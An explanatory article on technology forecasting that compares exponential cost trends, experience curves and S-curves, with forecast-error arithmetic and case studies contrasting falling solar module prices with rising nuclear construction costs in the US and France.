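# Telling real exponential trends from hype in technology forecasting

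## What counts as an exponential trend, and what counts as hype

Technology forecasting means predicting when a technology will appear, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. The definition in the US National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) ranges from the invention of a machine or process to its rate of diffusion. Some forecasters ask experts. Others use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a line or curve to past measurements and extending it.

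Extrapolation requires some regularity in the past. One that occurs often is an exponential trend, in which a technology gets better or cheaper by roughly the same percentage every year. Other technologies attract equally confident predictions but then stop improving, or never start. It can be hard to tell these apart at the time, partly because people use the same few words for quite different things.

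### Constant percentages

Suppose the performance of some device starts at 1 and doubles every two years.

| Year | Performance | Gain over the last four years | Logarithm (base 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | – | 0.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 16 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 64 | 48 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 256 | 192 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 768 | 3.0 |

On an ordinary chart, where equal heights stand for equal amounts, this series stays near the bottom for years and then shoots up. If the axis runs to 1,024, the year-8 value sits less than 2% of the way up, and the last four years account for three quarters of the height. But nothing special happened to the device in year 16. The "knee" people see in exponential curves comes from the choice of axis. A chart drawn in year 8, with an axis that stopped at 16, would also have had a flat start and a steep finish.

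On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100 because both are tenfold increases. The last column of the table rises by 0.6 every four years, so it plots as a straight line. The line's slope gives the improvement rate, the average yearly percentage change, and a bend in the line means that the rate has changed.

The ordinary chart misleads in the other direction when costs are falling. If a $100 item gets 10% cheaper each year, its price falls by $10 in the first year. Twenty years later it costs about $12 and its price falls by little more than a dollar a year, so progress seems to have stalled even though the rate is still 10%.

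The doubling time, in years, of a quantity growing at a yearly rate g is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the natural logarithm of 1 + g. Growth of 3% a year doubles a quantity in about 23 years, 10% in about 7, and 40% in about 2. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gets close enough. A cost that falls by 29% a year halves in two years, and the same progress can be described as 41% yearly growth in what a dollar buys.

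In this literature, "exponential" describes the shape of a curve, so an exponential trend can be slow, even though the word means "fast" in ordinary speech. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) report in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that beer production follows the same kind of curve as information technology, but at a lower rate.

### Cost against time, and cost against production

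Many of the long records are cost curves, which track the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a technology over time. Nagy and colleagues used this measure because it fits many different technologies, though they acknowledged that it is crude. No single number captures a computer's speed, storage capacity, size and price. The unit itself can also change. For example, a transistor inside a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate component of decades ago. A trend therefore describes a particular measure, and a technology can keep improving by one measure after it has stopped improving by another.

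Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general form of Moore's law leaves chips behind. It is the hypothesis that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time, which Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write as

p(t) = p₀ · e^(μt)

In this formula, cost depends only on t, the number of years since the start. The starting cost is p₀, e is about 2.718, and μ is the rate of change, which is negative when the technology gets cheaper. A μ of −0.105 means the cost falls 10% a year.

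Real data fluctuate, and forecasts depend on how the forecaster treats the fluctuations. One approach assumes a fixed trend line with scatter around it, so that a bad year gets made up later. Farmer and Lafond instead treat every shock as permanent, so the forecaster starts from today's cost and applies the average past rate of change. They found that this gave more accurate forecasts on average. It also means that one bad year, or even a lasting jump in cost, need not end a trend. They add that computers have improved faster than exponentially over very long spans, so an exponential trend may be a fair approximation only for 50 years or less.

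Wright's law puts production where Moore's law has time. It goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, and it is the hypothesis that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, meaning everything made so far. The formula in Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, amounts to

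log(cost) = log(cost of the first unit) + ω · log(cumulative production)

If the exponent ω is −0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts unit cost by 20%. A product that costs $100 when its makers have produced 1,000 units will cost $80 at 2,000 and $64 at 4,000. Economists also call this relationship the experience curve or the learning curve.

Wright's law and Moore's law often give the same forecast. If cumulative production doubles every two years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling works out to about 10.6% a year, which is the kind of steady exponential decline Moore's law predicts. Production tends to grow roughly exponentially, which is why Nagy and colleagues found the two laws almost equally accurate on past data.

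Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the pace of production changes. If every factory closed, the cost would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but stay where it was under Wright's law. The difference matters to a government considering whether to subsidize a technology, since under Wright's law buying more of it now makes it cheaper sooner. That holds only if experience causes the savings. Lafond and colleagues point out that falling prices may also cause production to grow, because people buy more of a thing when its price drops.

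### S-curves

No technology gains users exponentially forever, if only because the supply of users runs out. Growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling traces an S-curve. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, found this shape in 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. The simplest version is the logistic curve, which Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, gives as

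Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. The inflection point comes at half the ceiling on a logistic curve and earlier on other S-curves.

The beginning of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that forecasters have trouble telling them apart. If the device from the table had a performance ceiling of 1,000, it would reach 15.8 in year 8, compared with 16 on the pure exponential, a difference that measurement error would hide. In year 12 it would reach 60, compared with 64. The gap would become large only later, with 506 against 1,024 in year 20 and 804 against 4,096 in year 24. A forecaster who fits an S-curve early can easily get the ceiling wrong, usually by placing it too low.

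A logistic curve's yearly percentage growth falls from the start, in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. It is down by a tenth at a tenth of the ceiling and by half at the inflection point. On a logarithmic scale, the curve has therefore been bending for some time when it reaches its steepest point on an ordinary chart, so two people can look at the same data and disagree about whether growth is accelerating. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, lists this among common misreadings of S-curves and argues for treating the curves as empirical regularities rather than laws. Every exponential may well be an S-curve, but forecasters cannot use that to date the slowdown unless they know the ceiling.

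### Improving, spreading, transforming

People who are excited about a technology tend to claim together that it is getting better, that everyone will soon use it, and that it will change the economy, but each claim needs its own evidence.

Data on a technology's cost or performance over time help show whether it is improving, but not how many people or firms adopt it. A product can get cheaper every year and still cost more than its rival, or do a job that few people want done. Adoption can also outpace improvement, as when buyers take up a product whose cost has barely changed. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed extrapolation methods and excluded studies of adoption because its subject was performance.

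Writers use S-curves to show both how a product improves and how it spreads through its market, so the two are easy to confuse. The forum post *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* describes the common mistake of assuming that a product can't improve further once it has filled its market.

Economic transformation requires even more. If a task makes up 2% of all costs in an economy, a machine that did it for free would save about 2%, however quickly the machine's own cost had fallen. Larger effects have to come from new uses and from firms reorganizing around the machine, which a cost curve doesn't measure. The paper *AI as Normal Technology* applies a similar sequence to AI, from methods and capabilities to products, early adoption and finally adaptation. It warns that testing a model does not reveal whether the products built on it are useful.

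### Hype, by the date

Definitions of hype often rest on how people behave. An essay published by the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) defines it through promotion, exaggerated claims, collective frenzy and strong emotion. In *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams (2026) study it as an organized practice and a business in its own right. Both approaches suit research into markets and publicity. They are less useful for judging a forecast, because people also get into a frenzy over technologies that later fulfil their promise, and even a sober forecast can be very wrong.

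A hype episode is a period when published expectations for a technology far exceeded what happened by the predicted dates. Enthusiasm that turned out to be justified does not count. Identifying an episode therefore requires finding the prediction, the quantity it was about and its deadline, and then checking what happened.

Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked forecasts from the magazine *Technology Review* against sales figures, mostly for 2015. In each of 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, the magazine's editors had named ten technologies that would "soon have a profound impact on the economy". Seven of the 40 were too vague to match with any market. Of the other 33, four had sales above $10 billion and 14 had sales below $100 million.

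That is a poor record, though the scoring has weak points. Sales measure adoption, so low sales don't show whether the technology was improving. Funk also had to choose a date for "soon." Natural language processing, from the 2001 list, had sales of between $1 billion and $5 billion in his count, and large language models have since made it a far bigger business. A technology can go through a hype episode and still arrive, but late. Hype can also occur during a real exponential trend, if promoters promise improvement of 50% a year and the technology improves by 15%.

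Nobody can apply a definition based on dates until those dates have passed. Before then, a forecaster has to rely on indicators, which are facts observable at the time and meant to show whether a trend will last.

### Four outcomes and two errors

When the dates do pass, a much-discussed technology will usually have met one of four ends.

| Outcome | Record of cost or performance | Fate of the predictions |
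| --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement that lasts | Keeps close to its earlier rate | Extrapolations roughly hold |
| Measured improvement that stalls | Improves, then slows for good to near zero or far below the earlier rate | Extrapolations from before the stall fail |
| Improvement without the predicted adoption | Improves | Far fewer users or buyers than forecast |
| Promises with no measured improvement | Shows no progress, or does not exist | The dates pass with nothing to extrapolate |

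These verdicts are provisional. A trend that has lasted 30 years can still stall, and it takes several years of data to tell a stall from a temporary slowdown, especially since many of the series that Farmer and Lafond studied have only 15 or 20 data points. A technology with no track record may still work one day, but forecasters have no rate of improvement to project.

Forecasters can mistakenly dismiss a real exponential trend, usually because they expect a technology to grow by a fixed amount when it is growing by a fixed percentage. Someone who looked at the device in the table in year 12, saw a gain of 48 over the previous four years and assumed the same gain every four years would predict 160 for year 20. The actual figure is 1,024. Wagenvoort writes that energy forecasts that were too low have left governments with too little policy support and badly planned infrastructure.

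The opposite mistake is to believe in a false trend, where exponential growth is about to slow or was never measured in the first place. Governments, universities and cities spend money based on technology forecasts, and a false one can lead them to waste years of research funding or build infrastructure for a technology that never arrives. A forecaster who demands more proof before believing any trend will make this mistake less often, but will also recognize real trends later.

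## What datasets of technology costs show about forecasting

A forecaster can test how well extrapolation works on past data. In a hindcast, the forecaster makes a forecast using only the data up to some earlier year, then compares it with what happened. Any method will forecast a few products well by chance, so a fair test needs cost records for many technologies.

Béla Nagy and collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico, built the Performance Curve Database from such records, which come from research articles, government reports and market research. For their own test, they used 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They accepted any series that gave both cost (or price) and production, in unchanging units, for at least ten years without a gap. The series cover 10 to 39 years. Many of the chemical series stop around 1970 because they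 come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

### Comparing the laws

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas, including Moore's law and Wright's law. Goddard's formula replaces the cumulative production in Wright's law with the current year's production, on the theory that products get cheaper because factories get bigger. The other three were a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a mix of Wright and Goddard, and a mix of Wright and Moore proposed by the economist William Nordhaus. For each technology and each possible starting year, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data and measured the forecast errors in logarithms, so that a forecast of double the true cost counts as much as a forecast of half.

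The Nordhaus formula fitted past data well, but its forecasts had large, erratic errors. This is the usual sign of overfitting, where a formula has enough adjustable parts to match random variation in the past data as well as the trend. Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. The other five formulas did about equally well, though Wright's law was slightly ahead, Goddard's formula was weaker at short range, and Moore's law fell a little behind at long range.

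Forecast accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast, and none of them improves quickly.

### How large the errors get

A forecast of a single number is of limited use without some idea of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond worked this out for Moore's law, using a slightly different set of technologies from the same database. Their model, in which every shock is permanent, is a random walk with drift:

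y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change in that logarithm, and n(t) is the year's random shock. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K, which measures how volatile the technology's cost is.

To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes, multiplies it by τ, and adds the result to the logarithm of today's cost. The estimate is the total change over those m years divided by m, so only the first and last costs affect it. An unusual cost at either end will tilt the whole forecast.

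The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks will push the cost off course, and τ independent shocks have a combined variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ will also be somewhat off. Its variance is K²/m, and since the forecaster multiplies the estimate by τ, this adds K²τ²/m. Adding the two and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the forecast error:

K · √(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when τ = m, when the forecaster looks as far forward as the data go back. Beyond that, uncertainty about the trend contributes more to the variance than future random changes do. Uncertainty about the trend accounts for two thirds of the variance of a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, but less than a quarter when there are 33. The problem is severe for young series, including the record of how long a task AI models can complete.

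For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond's table gives μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15, and the data up to 2013 contain 33 yearly changes. Over ten years, the expected change in the logarithm of the price is −1.0, so the median forecast is e^(−1.0), or about 37% of the starting price. The standard deviation of the forecast error, also in logarithms, is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/33), or about 0.54.

Because K is estimated from 33 changes, the 95% range extends 2.04 standard deviations each way, based on Student's t distribution, instead of the usual 1.96. The logarithm of the price should change by between −2.10 and +0.10, which puts the price between 12% and 111% of its starting value. Under the model, there is still some chance that solar modules would be no cheaper ten years later, even after three decades of steady decline.

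That range is too narrow because it assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In the data, a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another one. This may be partly because many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, which spreads a single shock across two readings. Farmer and Lafond allow for this carryover by writing each shock as n(t) = v(t) + θ·v(t−1), where the v terms are independent surprises and θ is the share of last year's surprise that carries over. Shocks that carry over take longer to cancel out, so forecast errors are larger. Without the correction, the formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones.

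A θ of 0.63 gave the best match. For solar modules, it raises the ten-year standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.73 and widens the 95% range to between 8% and 162% of the starting price. But Farmer and Lafond chose that θ to fit the same errors it is used to explain, and averaging the estimates for individual technologies gives only about 0.25. The true standard deviation probably lies between 0.54 and 0.73.

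They tested the method by making more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, usually using just five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead. After the correction, the errors followed the predicted distribution fairly well, even though the products ranged from beer to DNA sequencing.

The method became more accurate when given more history, up to the 16 yearly changes used in the main test. This is good evidence that improvement rates are fairly stable. If they drifted a lot, data from 15 years ago would mislead the forecaster, and a shorter window would work better. Some of the series contain breaks where the trend changed, but too few to ruin the forecasts on average.

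Forecasts more than 11 years ahead were a little too optimistic. Few series are long enough to test such forecasts, so the evidence is thinner, but occasional stalls would produce this kind of error.

### Fast improvement and volatility

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement rate (measured as a yearly change in the logarithm), and this line accounts for 87% of the variation in K. They had no reason to expect this relationship. Faster progress may amplify fluctuations, or investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return.

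Putting three rows of their table into the simpler formula, without the correction for correlated shocks, gives these forecasts of cost ten years ahead:

| Technology | Yearly changes (m) | μ | K | Median, as share of today's cost | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beer (Japan) | 17 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 74% | 49% to 113% |
| Solar modules | 33 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 37% | 12% to 111% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 36 | −0.45 | 0.38 | 1.1% | 0.07% to 18% |

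The forecast for computer memory is by far the least precise, with the top of its range about 250 times the bottom, but the whole range lies far below today's cost. The forecast for beer spans a factor of only about two, but the forecaster can't be sure the price will fall. A fast trend therefore supports confident predictions about direction but not about timing. A forecaster who correctly expects memory to become much cheaper could easily be wrong by several years about when it will reach a particular price.

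### The technologies that are missing

These findings apply to technologies that were already improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including gas ranges, corn, gasoline, crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. That choice makes sense for a study of how improvement continues, but they applied the test to each complete record, including the later years that a hindcast is supposed to ignore. A forecaster partway through one of these series would not have known whether the technology would be among the 53 kept or the 13 removed.

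A larger problem arises earlier, in the selection of technologies. Nagy and colleagues gathered whatever series they could find, and a technology needs a decade of prices and production figures to have one. Machines that companies announced and demonstrated but never sold are therefore missing. Lafond and colleagues, who used most of the same data, warn that their series come from published studies of experience curves and probably have a strong sample bias.

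Suppose that out of 100 promised technologies, 20 start to get cheaper and 18 of those keep getting cheaper. A database of the 20 would correctly show that trends continue 90% of the time, which is useful for forecasting a technology that already has a trend. But someone judging a technology with no cost record needs to know that only 20 in 100 ever started to get cheaper, and they can't calculate that from a database that omits the other 80.

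Farmer and Lafond checked whether a few unusual series were driving their results by repeatedly removing about half of the technologies at random. Errors still grew with the length of the forecast in the same way, which suggests that the results don't depend on a few series, but the check can't detect a bias that all of the series share.

Price records also exist for many things that don't get cheaper. After inflation, coal cost about the same in 2013 as in 1890. Farmer and Lafond mention separate work on more than a hundred minerals, none of which changed in price by a factor of ten over a century. Exponential cost declines are common among manufactured products with good records, but not among goods in general.

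### Does production make things cheaper?

Moore's law and Wright's law perform almost equally well in hindcasts because production tends to grow exponentially. Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that if the logarithm of cost changes by μ each year and the logarithm of cumulative production grows by r, cost will follow Wright's law with an exponent of μ/r, whether or not production affects cost. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues measured a μ of −0.121 and an r of 0.318, which gives an exponent of −0.381. Their direct estimate of the exponent was −0.380.

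Fluctuations in production do little to distinguish Wright's law from a steady trend over time. If costs stopped falling when production slumped, that would favor Wright's law, but the law relates cost to cumulative production, a running total that smooths out such slumps. Lafond and colleagues showed that the variance of yearly growth in cumulative production is approximately the variance of yearly growth in production multiplied by tanh(g/2), where g is the average growth rate and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If production grows 10% a year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, cumulative production grows at about the same rate with a standard deviation of only 2.2 points.

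Lafond and colleagues tested 51 technologies and gave Wright's law a large advantage by supplying the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Wright's law still beat Moore's law only slightly. They also found that the savings from each doubling of cumulative production varied widely, from about 5% for wind turbines to 23% for solar modules and 44% for transistors. The 20% figure that people often quote for manufacturing in general seems to reflect the products that early researchers happened to study.

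Separating the effect of production from the effect of time requires a case where production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American military production during the Second World War. The government bought weapons because commanders needed them, and price was secondary. Orders climbed steeply, then dropped back. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had collapsed by the following spring, but the labor hours needed per car kept falling more or less continuously. This fits both Wright's law, since cumulative production was still rising, and steady improvement with time.

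No single product can settle the matter, so they pooled three sets of data and estimated the two effects together.

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Share of total cost decline due to the time trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of labor per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products, early and late in the war | 4% | 60% |
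| Prices in War Department contracts | 7% | 54% |

The "time trend" covers any steady improvement that would have happened regardless of how much a factory made, such as ideas from other industries. Roughly half of the decline in cost came from that trend and half from production experience. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. A Wright's law estimate that left out the time trend would have overstated the effect of production. Across the 523 products, each doubling of cumulative production appears to cut cost by almost 7% without the trend in the calculation, but by 4% with it.

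The contract data are the weakest of the three. They cover only a handful of military departments, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer left out the Quartermaster department, where the price of goods like clothing rose during the war. When they gave each remaining department its own time trend, the effect of production disappeared, although the margin of error was wide enough to include the original estimate. The labor data held up better under the same test. But labor is only part of cost, and factories were also adding machinery, which can cut hours per unit without any learning. There were no suitable figures on research spending, so research may explain some of the apparent effect of experience.

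Some technologies improve before production begins. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Funk and Magee, who found substantial technical improvement in products that had not yet gone on sale. Production experience can't explain this, so research and progress in neighboring fields presumably do. A real trend can therefore begin years before a technology has a market price, and a forecaster who looks only at price databases will miss that stage. Evidence of the early trend has to come from laboratory measurements, which are harder to compare across technologies than prices.

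The wartime results are encouraging but inconclusive for a government thinking of subsidizing an industry. They suggest that buying more of a product usually makes it cheaper, though by less than the standard learning curve predicts and by amounts that vary widely between products. Wartime factories mostly built fixed designs in bulk, so a young industry that redesigns its product every year may learn faster or slower.

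### Forecasting adoption

Adoption follows S-curves, so forecasting it takes a different kind of model. The August 2026 paper by Wagenvoort and colleagues does for adoption roughly what Farmer and Lafond did for cost. Their model is the Bertalanffy–Richards curve:

dY/dt = k · Y · [1 − (Y/L)^β]

The left side is how fast adoption grows, Y is the amount in use, and L and k are again the ceiling and the early growth rate. The exponent β controls how soon growth slows, and setting it to 1 gives the logistic curve. The paper uses 2/3 for every technology, which lowers the inflection point to about 46% of the ceiling and makes the approach to the ceiling slower than the early climb.

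Critics of S-curves have long argued that they are useless when people need them most. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a paper on transport and climate policy, argues that when one technology replaces another, a forecaster can't tell how long the change will take until the new one has passed half of the market. The usual error of placing the ceiling too low can also last a long time. In simulations, Wagenvoort still found it with 30% of the curve visible.

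Wagenvoort and colleagues get around this by using data from other technologies. Their Bayesian method starts with the range of growth patterns seen across the whole collection and narrows it as data on the particular technology come in. In hindcasts on their 120 mature technologies, the median error of the central forecasts was within a factor of two, even decades ahead and when the technology had reached only 5% of its eventual ceiling. About half of the forecasts could have missed by more.

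This result is impressive, but the researchers' choice of technologies limits what it means. According to Wagenvoort, they collected 1,362 series and filtered them down to 120, keeping only those that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. They needed this rule because a forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, but it also means that every technology in the test completed most of an S-curve. They also cut off any later decline, so the model never has to predict that a product will lose its users.

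The 5% figure is also difficult to use because nobody knows at the time when a technology has reached 5% of its ceiling. Suppose a new device has a million users. If it will eventually have 20 million, it is at 5% and most of its growth is ahead. If it will level off at 1.2 million, it is already at 83%. A niche product of the second kind could have entered the collection, since the rule compares each technology with its own ceiling. But statistics offices and historians rarely keep long records of products that few people used, and Wagenvoort acknowledges an unavoidable bias toward successful ones.

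The test also used some information that a forecaster in the past would not have had. The researchers chose β, and the setting for how much of one year's deviation carries over into the next, using the complete histories of all 120 technologies. They argue that this gave the method little unfair help because the settings are the same for every technology. They also repeated the analysis on a less heavily filtered set of 154 technologies and got similar results.

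Forecasts for technologies that are still growing are much less precise than "a factor of two" might suggest. Wagenvoort and colleagues expect solar panels to supply about 85 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today, but their 90% range runs from 18 to 290, a factor of 16. Solar power is an easy case in one respect, because it has already been growing for decades. For a product that has just gone on sale, the method can estimate how quickly it would spread if it followed the usual curve, but the 120 histories contain almost no information on how likely that is.

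## Solar modules and nuclear power: two energy technologies of the 1950s with opposite cost curves

Solar cells and nuclear power both came into practical use in the 1950s. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". That year Bell Laboratories demonstrated a silicon solar cell, and the *New York Times* wrote about harnessing the almost limitless energy of the sun. The first commercial nuclear power plant opened in 1956, and the satellite Vanguard I carried solar cells into orbit in 1958. Nuclear power looked more promising because its plants were soon supplying cities, while solar cells were so expensive that spacecraft remained their main market until about 1980.

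### The two records

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, which Farmer and Lafond convert to about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82, so the real price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, or 13% a year on average. The price fell fastest in the early years, and since 1980 it has fallen about 10% a year.

Over roughly the same period, the cost of electricity from new US nuclear plants doubled or tripled. This figure covers the whole cost of producing a kilowatt-hour, whereas the solar figure covers only the modules, and a solar plant also needs land, frames, wiring and labor. The records therefore show that solar modules were getting cheaper and nuclear power wasn't, but not which source of electricity was cheaper in a given year.

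Starting from the 2013 price of solar modules, Farmer and Lafond's method (with the larger correction for shocks that carry over) gives a median forecast for 2025 of about $0.25 a watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range of roughly $0.05 to $1.30. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. In 2025 Chinese manufacturers, who make most of the world's modules, were exporting them for roughly $0.10 a watt, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars. That price is within the forecast range but less than a third of the median, after a decline of about 18% a year since 2013. The comparison is loose because the 2025 figure is a rounded market price and doesn't continue the data series used for the forecast.

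Part of that decline occurred because Chinese firms had built more factories than the market needed and many were selling at a loss, not because the technology had improved. But even twice the actual price would have been well below the median forecast.

The latest US evidence on nuclear construction costs comes from two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) put the expected total at $25 billion, up from an initial estimate of $14 billion, and correctly thought it would rise further. After the reactors opened, the energy researcher Shangwei Liu gave their cost as about $15 a watt in the Belfer Center talk *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida, finished in the early 1980s, cost about $3.10 a watt in 2010 dollars.

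### Why modules got cheaper

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) worked out how much each change in design and manufacturing contributed to the fall in module costs in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*. They estimated that a module cost $29.07 a watt to make in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. They then wrote an equation that adds the costs of silicon, other materials and running the factory, and divides the total by the watts the module produces.

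Dividing credit among the improvements is hard because their effects multiply. Suppose two changes each halve the cost of a $100 product, bringing it to $25. Whichever comes first seems to have saved $50 and the other only $25, though they were equally effective. To correct for this, each change gets a share of the $75 saving equal to the logarithm of its own factor divided by the logarithm of the total factor, so here each gets $37.50. Kavlak and colleagues did this separately for silicon, other materials and factory expenses, then added up the results.

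| Change | 1980 | 2012 | Share of cost decline, 1980–2001 | Share of cost decline, 2001–2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency (sunlight converted to electricity) | 8% | 15.2% | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | – | – | 22% | 14% |
| Price of silicon, per kg | $126 | $26 | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per wafer (thickness shown) | 0.5 mm | 0.18 mm | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 90 cm² | 243 cm² | 11% | 16% |
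| Larger factories (yearly output) | 1 MW | 1,000 MW | 8% | 36% |
| Less waste (usable share of output) | 75% | 95% | 7% | 7% |

A small leftover term accounts for the rest. No single change dominated, and efficiency gains mattered less after 2001, just as factories were becoming very large. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that having many causes may explain why costs fell so steadily, since progress could slow in one area while continuing in others.

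The decline in module prices had one serious interruption, a silicon shortage from 2005 to 2008. Solar manufacturers had long used silicon that chipmakers rejected, but by about 2006 they needed more silicon than the whole chip industry, and the price of silicon shot up. Someone looking at module prices during the shortage could reasonably have thought the trend was over. Silicon producers then expanded, and the price of silicon came back down.

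Kavlak and colleagues also grouped the changes by the kind of work behind them. Public and private research and development accounts for 59% of the cost decline between 1980 and 2012, and economies of scale for 22%. Learning by doing, the small improvements that come from repeating the same factory work, accounts for only 7%. This split depends on judgment. For example, they credited thinner and larger wafers to research, though some of that progress may have come from learning by doing.

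The 7% figure is consistent with Wright's law, which fits solar modules well, because cost can fall with cumulative production for reasons other than practice. A growing market also pays for bigger factories and gives companies a reason to do research. If private companies did half of the research, market growth accounts for about 60% of the cost decline. Even if private research achieved nothing, which is unlikely, market growth would still account for about a third. Government subsidies for solar power in the 2000s therefore probably sped up the decline, mostly by enlarging the market.

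An engineering breakdown is less useful for predicting where a decline will end. Kavlak and colleagues modeled a 25% improvement in most variables from their 2012 values, along with zero waste and factories ten times larger. The modeled module cost fell to 44% of its 2012 level, or about $0.48. They meant this as a test of which variables matter most, and actual prices were far lower by 2025. Engineers tend to achieve a good deal more than the improvements they can foresee.

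### Why American reactors got more expensive

Eash-Gates and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the solar study, applied similar accounting to nuclear plants. They used overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest during construction. Across 107 US plants, overnight cost rose by about 115% with each doubling of total nuclear capacity.

Eash-Gates and colleagues separated out the four standard designs that US utilities had built in large numbers, and found that costs rose within all four. In three of them, the first plant was the cheapest. The data therefore don't support the explanation that repeated switches to newer and more expensive designs hid savings within each design.

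Detailed accounts for one of these designs cover 1976 to 1987. Hardware became more expensive over that period, but 72% of the cost increase came from indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings at the site. The federal database behind these accounts lists several causes: new safety rules, design changes during construction, crews redoing finished work, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale.

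The amount of steel workers installed per hour also fell by about 40% over those years, and the amount of concrete by half, a decline five or six times faster than in US construction as a whole. Workers interviewed at nuclear sites said they spent most of their scheduled hours unproductively, often because they lacked tools or materials or another crew was in the way.

The containment building, the airtight shell around a reactor, shows how a sensible redesign can raise costs. The reactor maker Westinghouse later introduced a design that uses natural air circulation for emergency cooling, so that the plant depends less on its operators in an accident. Air had to flow between the steel vessel and the concrete around it, so the two layers could no longer support each other, and the steel became five times as thick. The building cost more than twice as much in 2017 as in 1976, and most of the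 increase came with this redesign, which may well have made the plant safer.

Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute roughly 30% of the containment building's cost increase to safety staff and procedures that slowed work on site. Safety concerns also influenced the redesign, so that figure probably understates their full effect. The building was only 3% to 4% of total plant cost in the 1970s and 1980s, so it is a useful example but doesn't measure costs for the whole plant.

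Nuclear costs were already rising before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, which many people blame for the increase. The accident did make things worse, as regulators then demanded much more documentation and inspection. But Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that utilities had made 40% of their cancellations before the accident.

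### France, South Korea and China

If American regulation and disorganization were the whole problem, France should have avoided it. The French state ran the program through a single national utility, with stable rules and almost no effective opposition, and ordered reactors in standard series. It built 58 of them, enough to supply nearly 80% of the country's electricity. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, nevertheless described the program as a case of "negative learning by doing". Grubler (2012), in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, breaks down the cost by series:

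| Series | Reactors | Typical size (MW) | Average construction time (months) | Cost per kW (thousands of 1998 francs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 | 4.9 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 | 5.5 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 | 6.5 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,330 | 78 | 6.9 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 | 8.4 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 126 | 11.0–13.3 |

Grubler doubts that safety improvements explain much of the rise in construction costs. The national utility wanted larger reactors, French manufacturers wanted more French components, and the state research agency wanted technological leadership. They replaced a proven American design with increasingly French ones, and so lost the benefits of building the same design repeatedly. The cost of running the plants stayed flat.

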